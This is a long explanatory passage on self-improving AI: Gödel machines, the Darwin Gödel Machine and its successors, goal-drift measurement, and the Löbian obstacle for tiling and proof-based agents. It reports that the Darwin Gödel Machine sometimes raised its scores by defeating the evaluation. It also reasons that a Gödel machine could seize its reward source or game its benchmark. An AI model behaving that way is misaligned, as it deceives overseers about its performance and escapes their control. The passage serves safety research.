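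Fallenstein and Soares argued that this doubt doesn't cancel out, even though the machine would rely on the same axioms if it left itself alone. If the axioms contain a hidden contradiction, the unchanged machine could later prove anything, and it might happen to find a "proof" that leads it to the best possible policy. The present machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching is better. The lever rewrite avoids the problem because the new program doesn't rely on proofs, and the unchanged machine would miss a press that even the best later policy couldn't make up for.

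Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff complained in 2013 that the switching criterion was underspecified. This seems fair, because the right-hand side of the target theorem depends on what the machine will later prove, and Schmidhuber gave only informal examples of how the machine could reason about that.

### What the design does for goals

A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if it proves that the change is an improvement according to its current function. Schmidhuber was often asked whether the machine could install a bogus function with huge rewards, and he answered that it could not, because those rewards would have no value under the current function. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the machine is a realistic agent, but it relies on a proof where their model assumes a correct prediction.

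The protection is also meant to cover later rewrites. The utility of a switch includes the effects of every further rewrite the new program would make, so a proof about the first rewrite covers the rest. Yudkowsky's definition needed a self-referring clause to do this.

The design does not ensure that the goal is a good one. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two memory bits that only outside inputs can change are both 1. A machine with that goal has a reason to take control of whatever sends the signal. It could do so through a series of proved rewrites, and the global optimality theorem would hold for each. Schmidhuber also noted that if endlessly repeating one rewarding action is the best policy, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

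### Why nobody has built a full version

The search is hopelessly slow as it stands. If each instruction is one of two equally likely choices, a proof-writing program 100 instructions long has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, so the searcher may take 10^30 times as long to find a proof as that program takes to write it. Schmidhuber's guarantee about the search's speed ignores constant factors like this one. He hoped the machine would prove that it should switch to a faster searcher, but Fallenstein and Soares questioned this kind of rewrite.

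A much better theorem prover would help with the search for a proof, but it wouldn't supply the axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent built on a large language model. Even a tool for running tests, which looks like an obvious improvement, may help the agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. The effect depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on, and nobody has axioms from which to prove whether the tool would help in a given case.

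Schmidhuber was not worried that the machine would miss improvements it can't prove useful, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people adopt unproved improvements all the time, by trying them out and keeping what works.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which works by trial rather than proof. It began as a single programming agent made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), tools for running commands and editing files, and the code that connected them. The agent could rewrite this code, but the language model stayed fixed.

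The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance on a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
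4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software projects, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents' additions included finer control over file editing and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose the best.

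Two comparison runs suggest that letting agents rewrite themselves and keeping an archive of past versions both mattered. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

The gains also carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 percent and the evolved one 59.5 percent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot transferred less well to SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5 percent against the original agent's 20. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped to develop the system, acknowledges in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the system sometimes raised its score by defeating the evaluation instead of doing the task.

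### What a passed test leaves open

The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Some of this gap is expected, because choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a small sample favors agents that were lucky on that sample.

The uncertainty matters more for rare disasters. If an agent completes 60 tasks without a harmful action, we can be 95 percent confident only that it would act harmfully on fewer than about 5 percent of similar tasks. The result shows very little about other kinds of tasks. A proof could cover every situation that its axioms describe, including ones nobody thought to test.

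A test also covers only the agent that takes it, whereas a target theorem takes into account what the successor's own successors will do. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent better at programming will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a programming task. They made no such assumption about safety, and warned that if a benchmark leaves out a property people want, the system could move further from that property with each generation.

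Requiring proofs would not stop a system from gaming its evaluations, because a Gödel machine whose utility function was its benchmark score would game the benchmark if it could prove that doing so would raise the score. Zhang and colleagues suggested giving self-modifying systems one unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it. Goertzel had proposed a similar component, a fixed Goal Evaluator, in 2010.

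### The systems of 2026

Several later systems try to fill these gaps, though none of them returns to proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) questioned the assumption that a high-scoring agent will produce good offspring. Their system, which Schmidhuber helped design, rates an agent by the scores of its descendants. Its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. Rating agents this way comes closer to the comparison in the target theorem, but the system can learn only from descendants it has already built and tested.

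In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents were fixed. Other systems can change more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automatically designed optimization methods, a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit its own self-modification procedure, as could Gödel Agent, which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, adds Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a job.

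An agent could also change its language model by rewriting the code that trains it, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes a step in that direction. In 2024, a language model discovered and wrote a new algorithm for training language models.

A system called RQGM evolves its evaluators together with its agents. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that tests must improve as the system does, since an old test may no longer measure a more capable agent properly. RQGM also has a step that anchors the evaluators so that they don't change freely. Evolving the evaluators may help with outdated tests, but it makes goal stability harder to establish, because the standard for accepting changes also changes. A Gödel machine could adopt a new standard only after proving that the switch was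 better by the old one.

### Measuring drift

Even if nobody can prove that a system's goals will stay the same, it might be possible to detect when they start to change. In March 2026, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues tried this in *SAHOO* with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They gave it 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions, and ran up to 20 cycles of improvement on each task.

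Sahoo and colleagues' Goal Drift Index combines four kinds of change in the model's responses: meaning (weighted 0.38), the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They derived the weights from human judgements of drift in a trial of 18 tasks with three cycles each. A run stopped if the index passed 0.44, if the model broke all the constraints (such as a ban on making up facts) in a cycle, or if the answers stopped improving.

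| Type of task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Mean drift index | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least, and it was the only area where constraints were broken. In 91 of the 170 cases the model had made something up, and in 48 it was overconfident. Programs and calculations are easier to check, which may be why the constraints held in those areas.

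Sahoo and colleagues concluded that self-improvement can preserve alignment if it has safeguards like theirs, but the evidence for this is weak. The drift figures are low partly because the rules stopped any run that drifted too far. The paper also has arithmetic errors. It gives 173 of 189 tasks as 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another (the second is right), and it reports 117 relapses in a single task, although no task could run for more than 20 cycles.

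The index also measures changes in what the model writes, which can differ from changes in its goals. It would rise if the model learned to give better answers while keeping the same goals, and it could stay low if the model acquired a bad goal but had no occasion to act on it. Even if the index did track goals, the results would fall short of the guarantee Yudkowsky wanted, which would last for a billion rewrites, because the index trended upward in 68 of the 189 tasks within 20 cycles.

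## Tiling agents and the limit on a program trusting its own proofs

A Gödel machine has trouble approving a faster version of its own proof searcher, because it would have to trust proofs it hasn't seen yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this difficulty in their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They simplified the agent to isolate the question of how one generation can trust the next. An agent *tiles* if it approves the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, which approve similar agents in turn, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor.

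### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent has a goal G, for example that a town's water stays clean. It reasons in a fixed proof system T, which contains ordinary arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. It takes an action b only if T proves

b → G,

which means "if b happens, then G holds". The agent doesn't weigh probabilities or look for the best action. Any action with a proof will do, and if the agent finds none it does nothing, which the model treats as harmless.

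Building another agent is also an action. Suppose the parent is considering a child with the same goal, proof system and rule for acting, but a faster search. Before building it, the parent needs a proof that doing so will achieve G.

A parent that could work out everything the child will ever do, and prove each action safe, would hardly need the child. The child will also make observations that the parent can't foresee. Ten on-off sensors have 1,024 possible combinations of readings, and 300 sensors have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The parent therefore has to reason about the child's actions in general, without knowing which ones it will take. Fallenstein and Soares called this *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a technical report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced.

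The parent can read the child's code and confirm that the child's motors stay off until its proof checker accepts a proof of b → G. But this isn't enough to justify trusting the child's proofs in general. Because both use the same axioms, the parent should trust the child's proofs as much as its own, and it can't justify general trust in its own proofs within T.

### What a proof system can prove about itself

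Gödel found a way to give every formula and every proof a code number. The claim that T proves a statement φ then becomes the claim that some number encodes a proof of φ in T. Logicians write this as □φ. Even if φ is about water, □φ is only about whether a certain string of symbols, a proof of φ, exists. T is sound if □φ → φ is true for every φ.

Let ⊥ stand for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. A consistent system never proves ⊥, so the statement that T is consistent is

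Con(T) = ¬□⊥.

Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* shows that no consistent system T can prove Con(T) if T includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Con(T) is the statement ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so such a T cannot prove even this one instance of its own soundness.

*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, deals with all the other instances:

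If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥.

The derivation uses three facts about □. If T proves X, it also proves □X, because it can check a finished proof. T can also prove that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y, and that □X implies □□X. The derivation also uses a sentence L, built with Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to □L → φ. Roughly, L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

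Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), because T has proved line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by the second fact.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second fact again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, because L is equivalent to line 7.
9. □L, because T has proved L.
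10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

This holds for any statement φ. If φ were "the moon is made of cheese" and T could prove □φ → φ, then T would also prove φ.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief obey the same three rules and also include assumptions about an agent's trust in itself. These logics become inconsistent once they can express self-referring sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of them. The paper argues that these logics are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves and proposes two replacements.

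### Why a parent cannot approve an equal child

The parent would like to reason in T as follows:

1. If I build the child, it will take some action b.
2. The child takes b only if T proves b → G.
3. So □(b → G).
4. So b → G.
5. Since b happens, G holds.

The step from line 3 to line 4 needs □(b → G) → (b → G). By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if it already proves b → G for that action. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, forces the parent to check the child's possible actions one by one, which general trust was meant to avoid. If T did prove line 4 for every possible action, it would also prove that poisoning the reservoir keeps the water clean, unless it could show in advance that the child would never do that.

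The obstacle arises even when the child only proves theorems and never acts. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply written after discussions at a MIRI workshop, the mathematician Nik Weaver imagined a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude only that A is provable (□A). To conclude A itself, it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The machine can have the same problem without an assistant, because it may find a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A itself is too long for anyone to write down.

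A simple remedy for these two cases is to let □A permit any action that A permits, but two gaps remain. The machine might prove "A or □A" without proving either half, even though either half would be enough to act on. It might also prove that A(n) is provable for each number n, without being able to prove that A(n) is true for all n.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some proof system could close this last gap, and Weaver showed that no consistent system containing arithmetic can. For such a system T, let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that every A(n) is provable in T. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check proves A(n). If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could infer from this that A(n) is true for all n, it would prove its own consistency.

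Delegating actions is harder than delegating proofs because the parent has to establish in advance that every judgement the child will make is sound. Weaver suggested that a machine could avoid this problem by building only children that think but don't act. For a self-modifying AI, this might mean limiting which parts of its own code it can rewrite.

### Parent, child and grandchild

A parent agent can approve a child agent that uses a weaker proof system. The weakest system, T₀, is ordinary arithmetic. Each stronger system adds axioms stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, so a parent can trust proofs from any system below its own.

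| Agent | Proof system | Systems it can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | T₂: T₁ plus "whatever T₁ proves is true" | T₁ and T₀ |
| Child | T₁: T₀ plus "whatever T₀ proves is true" | T₀ |
| Grandchild | T₀: ordinary arithmetic | None of these |

The parent approves the child because T₂ includes the axiom that justifies line 4 for T₁. The child approves the grandchild in the same way. The grandchild can still act in the world, but it cannot approve a successor that relies on T₀, so the chain of successors ends there.

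Starting at a higher level only postpones this. A parent that used T₁₀₀₀ could have a thousand generations of descendants. A parent above all the numbered levels would have to put its child on a numbered level, and if it chose level one billion, there would be a billion generations left. Mathematicians can use infinite ordinals to define levels far beyond these, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

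Each generation also loses some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player eventually wins whatever order they cut the heads in. T₀ can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove the general statement because it can rely on T₀'s proofs being correct for every height.

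Losing one level out of a trillion may not matter much in practice, since a trillion levels would be plenty for the billion rewrites Yudkowsky had in mind. But he and Herreshoff wanted to understand why an agent shouldn't be able to trust an equal, and a built-in countdown doesn't explain that.

### A chain of trust with no last link

One tempting fix is to relax the agent's rule. The agent could count an action as acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable. In symbols,

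Acceptable(b) ↔ Safe(b) or □Acceptable(b).

Under this definition of Acceptable, the agent would approve any action, including poisoning the reservoir. The hope is that the chain of proofs will always end in a proof of safety, but □Acceptable(b) → Acceptable(b) follows immediately from the definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves Acceptable(b) for every action b.

Another idea is an endless sequence of systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each with an axiom that whatever the next one proves is true. No system has an axiom about its own proofs, but the systems are so alike that S₀ can prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in S₁ if every index in it goes up by one. Since S₀ trusts S₁'s proofs, it then trusts its own, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

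Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first escape repairs this by attaching a condition to each link. In the repaired version, the trust axiom of Sₙ is

ψ(n) → (whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true).

Here ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory usually used as a foundation for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, a finite computation can confirm ψ(n) for any particular n. Each agent can therefore confirm its own condition and approve its successor. But S₀ can't prove ψ(n) for all n, since this would prove that ZF is consistent. Raising every index in a proof may now make it invalid, so the argument against the simpler sequence fails.

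To see why S₀ is now consistent, suppose that it proved a contradiction. Some line of the proof would have to be false, and the only axiom that could be false is the one about trust. That axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and S₁ has proved something false. The same reasoning then applies to S₁ and to every later system, so ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent. A contradiction in S₀ would therefore let us prove that ZF is consistent using only arithmetic and a little extra machinery for talking about truth. But arithmetic with that addition is far too weak to prove the consistency of ZF.

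This gives an infinite sequence of agents, each able to approve the next and each with at least the strength of ordinary arithmetic. However, they all believe that ZF contains a contradiction. S₀ can prove that if ψ(n) held for every n, the index-raising argument would work and S₀ would be inconsistent. It concludes that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF contains a contradiction, and every later agent believes the same. This belief could do harm. An agent might approve a plan to search for a contradiction in ZF and turn on the water filters only when it finds one, because it can prove that the search will end, and then wait forever.

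### Trust with an unspecified number

The second escape, *parametric polymorphism*, lets all the agents use exactly the same system. It adds a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for a natural number that the axioms never specify. Call the result Tκ. Its trust axiom is:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Trusting another agent's proof therefore lowers κ by one. Suppose that φ(κ) means "the water stays clean for κ steps", and that an agent acts only if it proves that its action will keep the water clean for κ steps. When the parent sees that the child has such a proof, it can conclude only that the water will stay clean for κ − 1 steps after the child is built. But building the child takes one step, which brings the total to the κ steps the parent needs. The child can approve a grandchild by the same argument, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

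The axioms are consistent for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the trust axiom doesn't apply and ordinary arithmetic satisfies the rest. If the axioms all hold when κ is 5, then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the trust axiom requires when κ is 6. So the axioms hold for 6, and by the same reasoning for every larger number. Someone outside the system can conclude that the water will stay clean for as many steps as they like.

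The agent can't draw that conclusion. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because it would then trust all its own proofs of statements that don't mention κ. It's unclear what κ means from the agent's point of view, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe in Tκ. The paper's abstract describes the puzzles of rational coherence as "only partially addressed" by its methods.

Weaver's own solution used a different kind of self-trust, based on a predicate "assertible", which means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting a statement. The axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse, and they don't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these limits, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It can also prove that its consistency is assertible, though not that it is consistent.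 An agent that acts on assertible statements can use its assistant's proofs, which closes both remaining gaps.

Weaver still needed an odd device for a chain of agents that act. He introduced unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one larger than the next. Ordinary natural numbers can't decrease forever, but any finite part of the list is consistent, so the whole list is too. The first agent must prove a statement that repeats "it is assertible that" κ₁ times before "the goal holds", while the second needs only κ₂ repetitions. Weaver thought any solution would probably be similarly nonstandard unless somebody changed the problem.

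### An implementation in a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then a computer scientist at Cambridge, implemented a version of these ideas in working software. They used HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them). HOL4 is based on higher-order logic (HOL), and Kumar and others had already described that logic inside itself. This gave Fallenstein and Kumar an "outer" HOL to work in and an "inner" HOL to reason about.

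Fallenstein and Kumar wanted theorems of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove all of these on its own, so they added the assumption from set theory that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. Set theorists often study such assumptions, though their standard axioms can't prove them.

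Given the assumption, the software takes a suitable statement φ and produces the theorem automatically. Earlier work had shown that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every structure that satisfies its axioms. The new work builds a model in which the terms of φ mean the same as they do in outer HOL. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore also true in outer HOL.

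This works only once, because the proof in inner HOL can't use outer HOL's assumption that the large cardinal exists. If outer HOL assumes two such cardinals, one larger than the other, it can justify inner proofs that assume one. Each further cardinal allows another level, just as T₂ can justify proofs in T₁, and T₁ can justify proofs in T₀.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If updates have to leave the replacement mechanism alone, it is enough to verify that mechanism once. The harder case allows an update to change the mechanism too. For this they used *model polymorphism*, a relative of parametric polymorphism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof of

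for every t, if there are t nested large cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

The software proves that whenever inner HOL has such a proof, Safe(t, v) holds if there are t + 1 nested cardinals. Trusting inner HOL's proofs requires the extra cardinal, but installing v uses up one update, so the numbers match again. Later versions can use the same principle. Covering any number of updates requires assuming that arbitrarily long nests of these cardinals exist, which follows from the existence of a still larger one called a Mahlo cardinal.

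The software took about 1,800 lines of code, with another 1,000 lines of proof scripts. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the reasoning that a self-replacing system would need but did not build such a system. Toy agents that reason this way were to be the next step. MIRI explained in *New paper* (2015) that researchers who worked only on theory might misjudge where the engineering problems would be. The project ran into problems that the theory hadn't suggested, mostly because HOL statements can contain variables that stand for types.

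Milawa, an earlier theorem prover, has an easier way to replace its own proof checker. It accepts a new checker if someone proves that every statement the new one accepts was already provable with the old one. This doesn't require Milawa to prove that its theorems are true, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. This method wouldn't be enough for the water agent, which must verify that what its child proves about the water is true.

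Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, extends this kind of checking to programs that can change the rules they run by. Each change must come with a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that it does not alter the results of existing programs. In Amin's example, one change lets the system treat a number as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A language model can write both the change and the proof, since the small program that checks proofs will catch its mistakes. The system can also change its rules for accepting changes, but only with permission from the level above. An independent proof checker makes the final check, so the system doesn't have to establish its own soundness. Amin leaves the theory of this kind of repeated self-reference open.

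### Probability and limited computing power

Yudkowsky considered the Löbian obstacle less important than two other problems, which the 2013 paper stated but did not solve. The first is that realistic agents have to act on probabilities, and the second is that they have limited computing power.

The first problem arises in an agent made of two parts, an untrusted program that suggests actions with proofs and a trusted one that checks them. In logic, new information never invalidates a proof, so if the suggester withholds information, the agent can at worst miss a good action. But new information can change a probability, so withholding it can also lead the agent to take a bad action. Suppose the agent accepts any bet with an expected payoff of at least $20, and a bet pays $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The expected payoff is $30, so the agent accepts. If the suggester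 has data showing that the coin landed tails and leaves it out, the agent takes a bet it should refuse, even though every step of the checker's calculation is correct.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's workaround was to make the agent observe every uncertain quantity before acting. That restores trust between parent and child agents, but an agent that can act only after its uncertainty is resolved isn't really reasoning about probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead studies tiling for agents that maximize expected utility.

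Limited computing power causes a different difficulty, because an agent can't examine every action to find the best one. It could settle for any plan that is good enough, but that standard permits absurd plans. Suppose the agent needs an expected utility of at least 2 × 10¹⁵ and finds an action worth 10¹⁶. It could choose a plan with a 30 percent chance of taking that action, a 60 percent chance of doing nothing, and a 10 percent chance of destroying 10¹⁶ units of value. This plan qualifies because its expected utility is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵.

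An agent could also keep a current plan and switch whenever it finds a better one, as a Gödel machine does. Suppose it must save humanity from an asteroid and starts with a plan to do nothing. The first alternative it finds would save a thousand people and then shut the agent down. This is better than doing nothing, so the agent switches and never finds the plan that would have saved everyone. Schmidhuber meant to prevent this by having the machine compare switching with continuing to search, but the comparison is underspecified.

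Even for proofs, nobody knows how much Löb's theorem affects an agent with limited computing power. If T has a k-symbol proof of □φ → φ, it also has a proof of φ, but that proof may be much longer. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of open problems for mathematicians, asks how much longer. If the length grows only moderately with k, and somebody can work out the constants for a standard proof system, agents could calculate how much computing power they need before arguments of this kind apply to them.

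### The dispute over relevance

Yudkowsky announced the paper in a LessWrong post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, and a commenter named Jonah asked why this particular model should matter. He argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. He thought there might be ten billion models about as likely as this one, so work on any one of them would have a tiny chance of being useful. Because the only known general intelligence is the human mind, his best guess was that the first artificial one would also consist of many specialized parts, without a mathematically defined utility function. He proposed waiting until it was clearer what such systems would look like. He pointed out that bridge builders didn't have to consider every possible bridge, because they learned from experiments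 which materials were too weak for any design.

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection in the post. With unlimited computing power, a machine could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end. Knowing this doesn't get anyone close to building Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't describe even the unlimited player would be confused about chess itself and have no hope of building a limited one. He argued that, in the same way, people who can't solve the simple problems in the paper must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He admitted he couldn't be certain the two cases were alike.

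He replied to Jonah that a wrong answer in research can still be useful, unlike a wrong guess at a password. Programmers reuse ideas from one program to another, even though every program is different. He would also have welcomed a paper on how an economy could build another economy while preserving its basic prices. He said that if someone responded to the tiling paper with a list of five important properties that its agents lacked, that alone would make the effort worthwhile.

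The chess analogy is a good defence of starting with unlimited computing power, but Jonah mainly doubted whether an ideal AI would act on proofs. The rules of chess determine what a perfect player does, and Deep Blue's search was a cut-down version of that, but no such rules establish that an ideal AI would use proofs. Yudkowsky allowed that the eventual solution might not use theorems, though he expected it to have some logic-like properties.

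In the same discussion, a graduate student in machine learning found most of MIRI's model reasonable but thought it separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since any program that learns already modifies itself. Another participant answered that the important case is an agent that can predict how it will change and judge whether the change will improve its decisions. Ordinary learning programs don't reason about themselves in this way.

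Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) noted that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks that don't need a proof before they act, so they fit the critics' view of the field's direction better than they fit the tiling model. The theorem still limits anyone who wants an AI to certify its successor by proof, however the AI was made. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification, and proposes a design for self-improvement that requires only approximate trust in a successor, over a limited period.

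## Agents that decide and cooperate by searching for proofs

A tiling agent takes any action that it can prove will achieve its goal, without checking whether another action would be better. In the same years, people around MIRI also designed agents that choose by comparing what they can prove about each action, and programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Löb's theorem explains how an agent that compares actions this way could take the smaller of two payments, and how two of these programs can end up cooperating.

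### Choosing an action by proof

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer and research associate of the Singularity Institute, described an agent of this kind in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it considers what would happen if its algorithm gave a certain output everywhere the algorithm runs.

In Slepnev's model, the world is a program U that returns a payoff. The agent is a program A inside U, and it can read the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a payoff u such that its proof system proves

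A = a → U = u,

which means "if I take action a, I get u". It then takes the action with the highest payoff. Slepnev gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a statement has a proof. No real computer can do this for every statement, so the model defines a good choice without offering a practical way to compute one.

The method does well on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs A. It follows from the code of U that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes only the second box. An agent that treats the contents as fixed would take both, since this adds $1,000 whatever the second box holds, and would get only $1,000.

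Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* applies the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a player assumes that its opponent cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so it defects. But if the opponent is an identical program, both must make the same choice, so each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A proof-based agent can prove this and cooperate. Many decision theorists consider defection rational even against a perfect copy.

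### Five dollars or ten

Suppose U offers the agent a choice between $5 and $10. The agent should prove that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 10, and then take the $10. But in logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true.

Fallenstein was the first to see that this could mislead a proof-based agent. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derived the failure line by line. In the derivation, the agent tries possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows and stops at the first proof it finds for each action. For the $5 it tries a payoff of 5 first, and for the $10 it tries 0 first. It reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

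1. PA proves "if A takes the $5, it gets 5", directly from the code of U.
2. Suppose PA also proves that A takes the $5. It then proves that A does not take the $10.
3. So PA proves "if A takes the $10, it gets 0", because the condition is false.
4. The agent tries 0 first, so it finds this proof and records 0 for the $10.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that A takes the $5, then A takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that A takes the $5. PA is sound, so A does take it. Every statement the agent relied on is true. There is also a proof that taking the $10 pays 10, but the agent stopped searching before it found that proof. If it had tried 10 first, it would have taken the $10.

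An unlucky search order can lead the agent to a bad choice, and so can an untrustworthy helper that supplies only valid proofs. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev had a separate helper program supply the proof, which the agent checks before acting. Let X be the statement "taking the $5 pays 5, and not taking it pays at most 5". The helper looks for a proof of X. If one exists, the helper delivers it and the agent takes the $5, which makes X true. PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X, so the helper finds a proof and the agent takes the $5.

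### What each repair costs

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on the problem with Slepnev, proposed a rule that the agent applies before anything else. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. The rule's inventors called it "playing chicken with the universe". If such a proof existed, the agent would take the action and PA would have proved something false, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't dismiss the $10 by proving that it won't take it.

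The drawback is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen also found it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, which is a gap in a programme about self-modification. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

Another repair is to have the agent look for proofs of the highest payoffs first. In the example, it starts by searching for a proof in PA that taking the $5 pays 10. PA could prove this only by proving that the agent won't take the $5, but finding that proof would make the agent take it, so PA would be unsound. The agent therefore finds no such proof, moves on to the $10, proves that taking it pays 10, and takes it. Benson-Tilsen showed that for agents of this type, which know their own search order, no other order guarantees the best result in every case.

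This works only when the agent is analysing itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagined using the procedure to advise a different program, which chooses between High, Medium and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The program always chooses Low. PA proves that it never chooses Medium, so PA also proves that if the program chooses Medium, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The procedure also fails when chance affects the outcome, because there may be no proof that an action leads to a particular payoff.

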